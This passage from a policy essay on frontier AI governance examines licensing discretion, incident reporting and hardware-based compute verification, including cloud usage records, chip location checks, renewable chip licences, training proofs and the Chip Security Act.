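Developers can't plan around licensing criteria they haven't seen. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", although the White House denies approving releases.

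The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds a related fault in the June 2026 order. The director of the NSA both sets the cyber standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers' money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The article also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for trusted partners. Adding an assessor takes time, which is a real drawback in a 30-day review.

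There is a good case for leaving officials some discretion, but a regulator could still publish which abilities it tests, who decides and how long the decision takes, without publishing the tests themselves. Discretion helps because companies can design around published limits, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. Officials also can't list every dangerous ability a future model might have, and they may need to act within hours of discovering one.

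Emergency orders could expire unless officials gave reasons for them. The deadline would have to be short, since the order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days and a 30-day deadline would not have affected it. Appeals need to be quick for the same reason. An article in Lawfare discusses an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to a federal court, and says the executive branch is considering such a body. It would bring technical knowledge into rule-making, but the companies it regulates could capture it.

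Regulators also need to find out whether a rule worked. Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow list of harms. If these reports included each model's training compute, officials could see whether serious incidents were coming from models below the threshold. But even compulsory reporting systems for vaccine reactions miss many cases, and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents in the United States may cost billions of dollars over ten years.

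Officials should compare how much compute Chinese companies rent before and after the remote-access rule takes effect, then look for changes in those companies' models. For access licensing, they should record when an equally capable model appeared elsewhere and how many vulnerabilities defenders fixed before then.

Somebody must then be able to act on the results. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. At present, CAISI tests models, the NSA's director decides which ones are covered, the commerce secretary issues the orders, and the states set their own thresholds. The European Commission holds more of these powers itself, though it may not have enough staff to use them fully.

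## Verification built into chips and data centres

The EU's compute threshold depends on figures that developers calculate themselves, and export controls depend on what buyers tell exporters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, reports that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check reported training compute. The survey covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or limiting chip use. Ansari rated each one as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative, and chose the more cautious rating where published sources disagreed. A companion paper, *Beyond Training*, defines "near-term" as roughly two to three years and "requires R&D" as five to ten.

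The table is ordered roughly from most to least ready. The readiness assessments for location checks and link limits are based on other evidence, not Ansari's ratings.

| Feature | What it reveals or prevents | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Currently deployable |
| Workload classifiers | Whether a job looks like AI training | Currently deployable with honest customers; near-term against evasion |
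| Customer checks | Who is behind an account | Near-term |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia's software covers more than 100,000 chips |
| Renewable licences | Stop a chip that lacks permission | Requires R&D |
| Signed training records | How a developer trained a model | Among the least mature |
| Limits on fast links | Stop owners from combining chips into a large cluster | No such chips existed in 2024 |

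### What cloud providers can already see

Cloud providers record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. A regulator could estimate training compute from these records. At 30% of peak speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 9.4 million H100-hours, so a provider could report any customer that passed half that number. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for warnings of this kind, which would not require the provider to look at the customer's data or code.

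A customer could avoid the warning by dividing the work among five providers, so that each would see fewer than 2 million hours. Splitting a single pretraining run that way is difficult because the chips need fast links, but a developer could easily do its pretraining with one provider and its reinforcement learning with another. Customer checks have the same weakness, since someone refused by one provider can try another. Providers would have to share information to prevent this. Providers' records also leave out chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

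Chip-hours don't show what a customer is doing, so researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI training from signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the processors are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be false if training runs were rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier correctly labels 95% of each kind of job. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when a customer disguises a training run.

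Officials can also use electricity meters or infrared images to find large undeclared data centres. But a data centre running weather forecasts can draw as much power as one training a language model, and nobody has published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use.

### Measuring where a chip is

A location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

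1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from that chip. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The signal travels both ways, so the chip's maximum distance from the server is the signal's speed multiplied by half the delay. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km at the speed of light, or about 1,000 km in optical fibre, where light is a third slower. For a firm guarantee, officials should use 1,500 km, because a radio link through the air is almost as fast as light in a vacuum. Each millisecond the chip spends on signing adds 150 km to this maximum.

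Whether this is accurate enough depends on where the server is. Hainan, China's island province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Bangkok is only about 830 km from the southern tip of Yunnan, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about 5.5 milliseconds to show the same. In Hanoi, roughly 130 km from the Chinese border, it would have to arrive in less than a millisecond. Officials can narrow the area by using several servers, because the chip must be within range of every one that gets a quick reply.

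A slow reply doesn't show that a chip has moved, since the network may just be busy. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't find a missing one. If a smuggler disconnects a chip from the internet, officials know only that it has stopped responding.

The check locates the secret key, which may not be where the chip is. Someone who copied the key out of a chip in Shenzhen could have a cheap computer in Singapore respond in its place. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, describes delay-based checks as promising and mentions demonstrations on Nvidia H100s. A demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how well the method would work against a smuggler with a laboratory.

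A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Jensen Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips it had deployed there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Megaspeed normally rented out chips without moving them, so even a perfect count would not identify its Chinese customers.

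### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where their chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. By July the bill's supporters expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reproduced by Senator Jim Banks.

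In early December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but has passed one every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict the remote access that location checks can't detect.

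The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-centre chips sent abroad. Commerce can accept any of these:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually an American one, that it still controls all the chips
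- location checks with a trusted server
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chips

Commerce could vary the requirement by region and by buyer. It could also keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and current user. If the law took effect in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due a year later. Commerce would then study stronger mechanisms, but might not require them until late 2030.

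Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that location checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The magazine also considers them the hardest to evade. But the bill doesn't require them, and the alternatives could be much weaker. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal experience, correctly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that if inspections are only "periodic", a buyer can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits.

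The bill also gives companies a reason to cooperate by asking Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips that have the new mechanisms. A buyer in a high-risk country might accept tracking to get its chips sooner.

### Nvidia's software

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that Huang was still claiming in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course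 we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS. Tom's Hardware reports that earlier versions estimated location partly from network delays. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. It supports the Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200), but can confirm a chip's authenticity cryptographically only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

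This is the largest known use of location software on AI chips, but coverage is still small. Nvidia says the software runs on 100,000 chips, about 1.5% of the 6.75 million that McGuire assumed it would make in 2026. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for companies that refuse. But Nvidia has leverage because neoclouds depend on its chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said that the new compliance work was time-consuming, but that his company would install the software if this helped customers get approval.

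### Chips that need a renewed licence

A location check can show officials that a chip may be missing, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the chip. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

In one design, the chip stores an allowance of operations and subtracts each one it performs. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. The chip checks the licence's digital signature against a key that the manufacturer permanently built in, and a fresh random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. An allowance of 8 × 10^20 FLOP would last an H100 about a month at 30% of peak speed, so a smuggled chip would soon become useless.

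But the allowance doesn't control what the chip computes. A month's allowance for 20,000 H100s would add up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a training run above the EU limit or for a very large number of ordinary answers. The licensing body would need cloud records or inspections to find out how the chips were used.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to meter AI compute in hardware. Petrie's design would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to switch off essential circuits. With 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to disable many of them, but they would be physically exposed. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure and might slow the chip. The cheapest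 approach adapts the performance counters already in H100s. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, because the counters were designed for debugging and software can reach them.

Ansari cites a separate review that found no working prototype of these on-chip mechanisms. He recommends the existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and sealed processors where they may not. He also argues that hardware does not have to be tamper-proof if inspectors can later see that someone has tampered with it, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. This works only where inspectors can visit, which excludes smuggled chips.

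### Signed records of training runs

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), from which most proposals for proving how a developer trained a model derive, proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model from each training run. An inspector could then read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run had produced them. To check the answer, the inspector would repeat a short part of that run and see whether it led to the same weights.

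Inspectors need to check only a small share of chips. If a secret run uses 1% of a country's chips and leaves a fingerprint on each, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one that was used (1 − 0.99^300). If the run uses only 0.1%, inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. They can sample only chips they know exist, so Shavit's plan also requires governments to track chips from the factory. The register allowed under the Chip Security Act could help, though the act's requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States.

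Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested related methods in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One helps check whether a developer used the data it claims, because models temporarily fit their most recent training data unusually well. In experiments on models far smaller than today's frontier systems, the checks caught a wide range of faked records, including every attack known from earlier work on proofs of training. Ansari still counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, although a treaty would badly need it.

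### Limits on linking chips together

Heim and colleagues proposed chips that can form fast links with only a fixed number of others, which would restrict large training runs without affecting most other work. A group of 256 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^25 FLOP at 30% of peak speed, but could still serve users or train small models.

The limit works because groups of chips must exchange results during training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, one exchange transfers about 200 gigabytes. This takes half a second at the A800's link speed of 400 gigabytes a second. At one gigabyte a second it takes more than three minutes, which would be far too slow if the groups had to exchange results after every training step.

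Developers could respond by exchanging results less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that matched ordinary training on small language models with 500 times less communication. If that held for the larger model, the three-minute exchange would add 0.4 seconds per step. A limit on fast links therefore needs frequent updates, but manufacturers cannot rewire the millions of chips they have already sold.

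### Chips already sold

New hardware features reach the world's computing power only as new chips replace or outnumber old ones. If the total grows r-fold a year, all new chips have the feature and no old ones wear out, then after t years:

share with the feature = 1 − 1/r^t

The Institute for Progress expected China's computing power to grow about 1.9-fold in 2027. If computing power doubles each year (r = 2), half of it would have the feature after one year and 90% after 3.3 years. If it grows 1.5-fold each year (r = 1.5), reaching 90% would take 5.7 years. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would first need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls. If they began now and r stayed at 2, the controls would cover 90% of computing power between late 2031 and early 2034.

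Even then, the remaining 10% would equal all the computing power that existed when the first chips with these controls went on sale, or roughly 3 to 16 times today's total. Old chips would also do more as training methods improved. Hardware controls could therefore limit the next generation of frontier training runs while doing little to stop existing capabilities from spreading. Location-check software can reach older chips much sooner, but only if their owners install it.

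American requirements do not cover Huawei's chips. If buyers abroad dislike tracking, the requirements may help Huawei sell to them. The June text lets Commerce waive the rules if foreign chips without such mechanisms become plentiful enough to put American companies at a disadvantage. That could happen just as Chinese production becomes significant.

All these features also work better for large training runs than for inference, which developers can spread across small groups of chips in many places and across accounts that look unrelated.

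### Backdoors, privacy and the power to switch off

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Critics in the United States also worry that tracking features would create security risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers new ways into American chips and the systems that use them.

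The act's June text says only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms such as a kill switch, and it leaves Commerce's other powers as they are. Supporters therefore overstate it when they reply that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* puts it. Still, a chip that signs a random number gives an outsider no control over its work. The extra risk comes mainly from the software that handles the exchange, which independent experts can review if the code is public. For operators that keep sensitive systems off the internet, inspections would be safer than location checks.

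Privacy concerns depend on what the operator has to share. A map of data centres may be commercially or militarily sensitive, and the bill tells Commerce to be flexible in countries with strict data laws. Training records could expose a developer's methods, although Shavit suggests that inspectors could check them in a data centre both sides trust. None of the location checks require monitoring individual users' requests.

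Renewable licences raise a more serious objection, because whoever controls the signing key could shut down data centres in another country by refusing to renew. In June 2026 a letter from Commerce cut off Fable 5 users around the world within hours. With licensed chips, a similar order could also stop models that hospitals and banks run themselves. Requiring signatures from several countries or making licences last for years would make abuse harder, but longer licences would also keep smuggled chips working for longer. An ally would have good reason to refuse such chips unless it held one of the keys.
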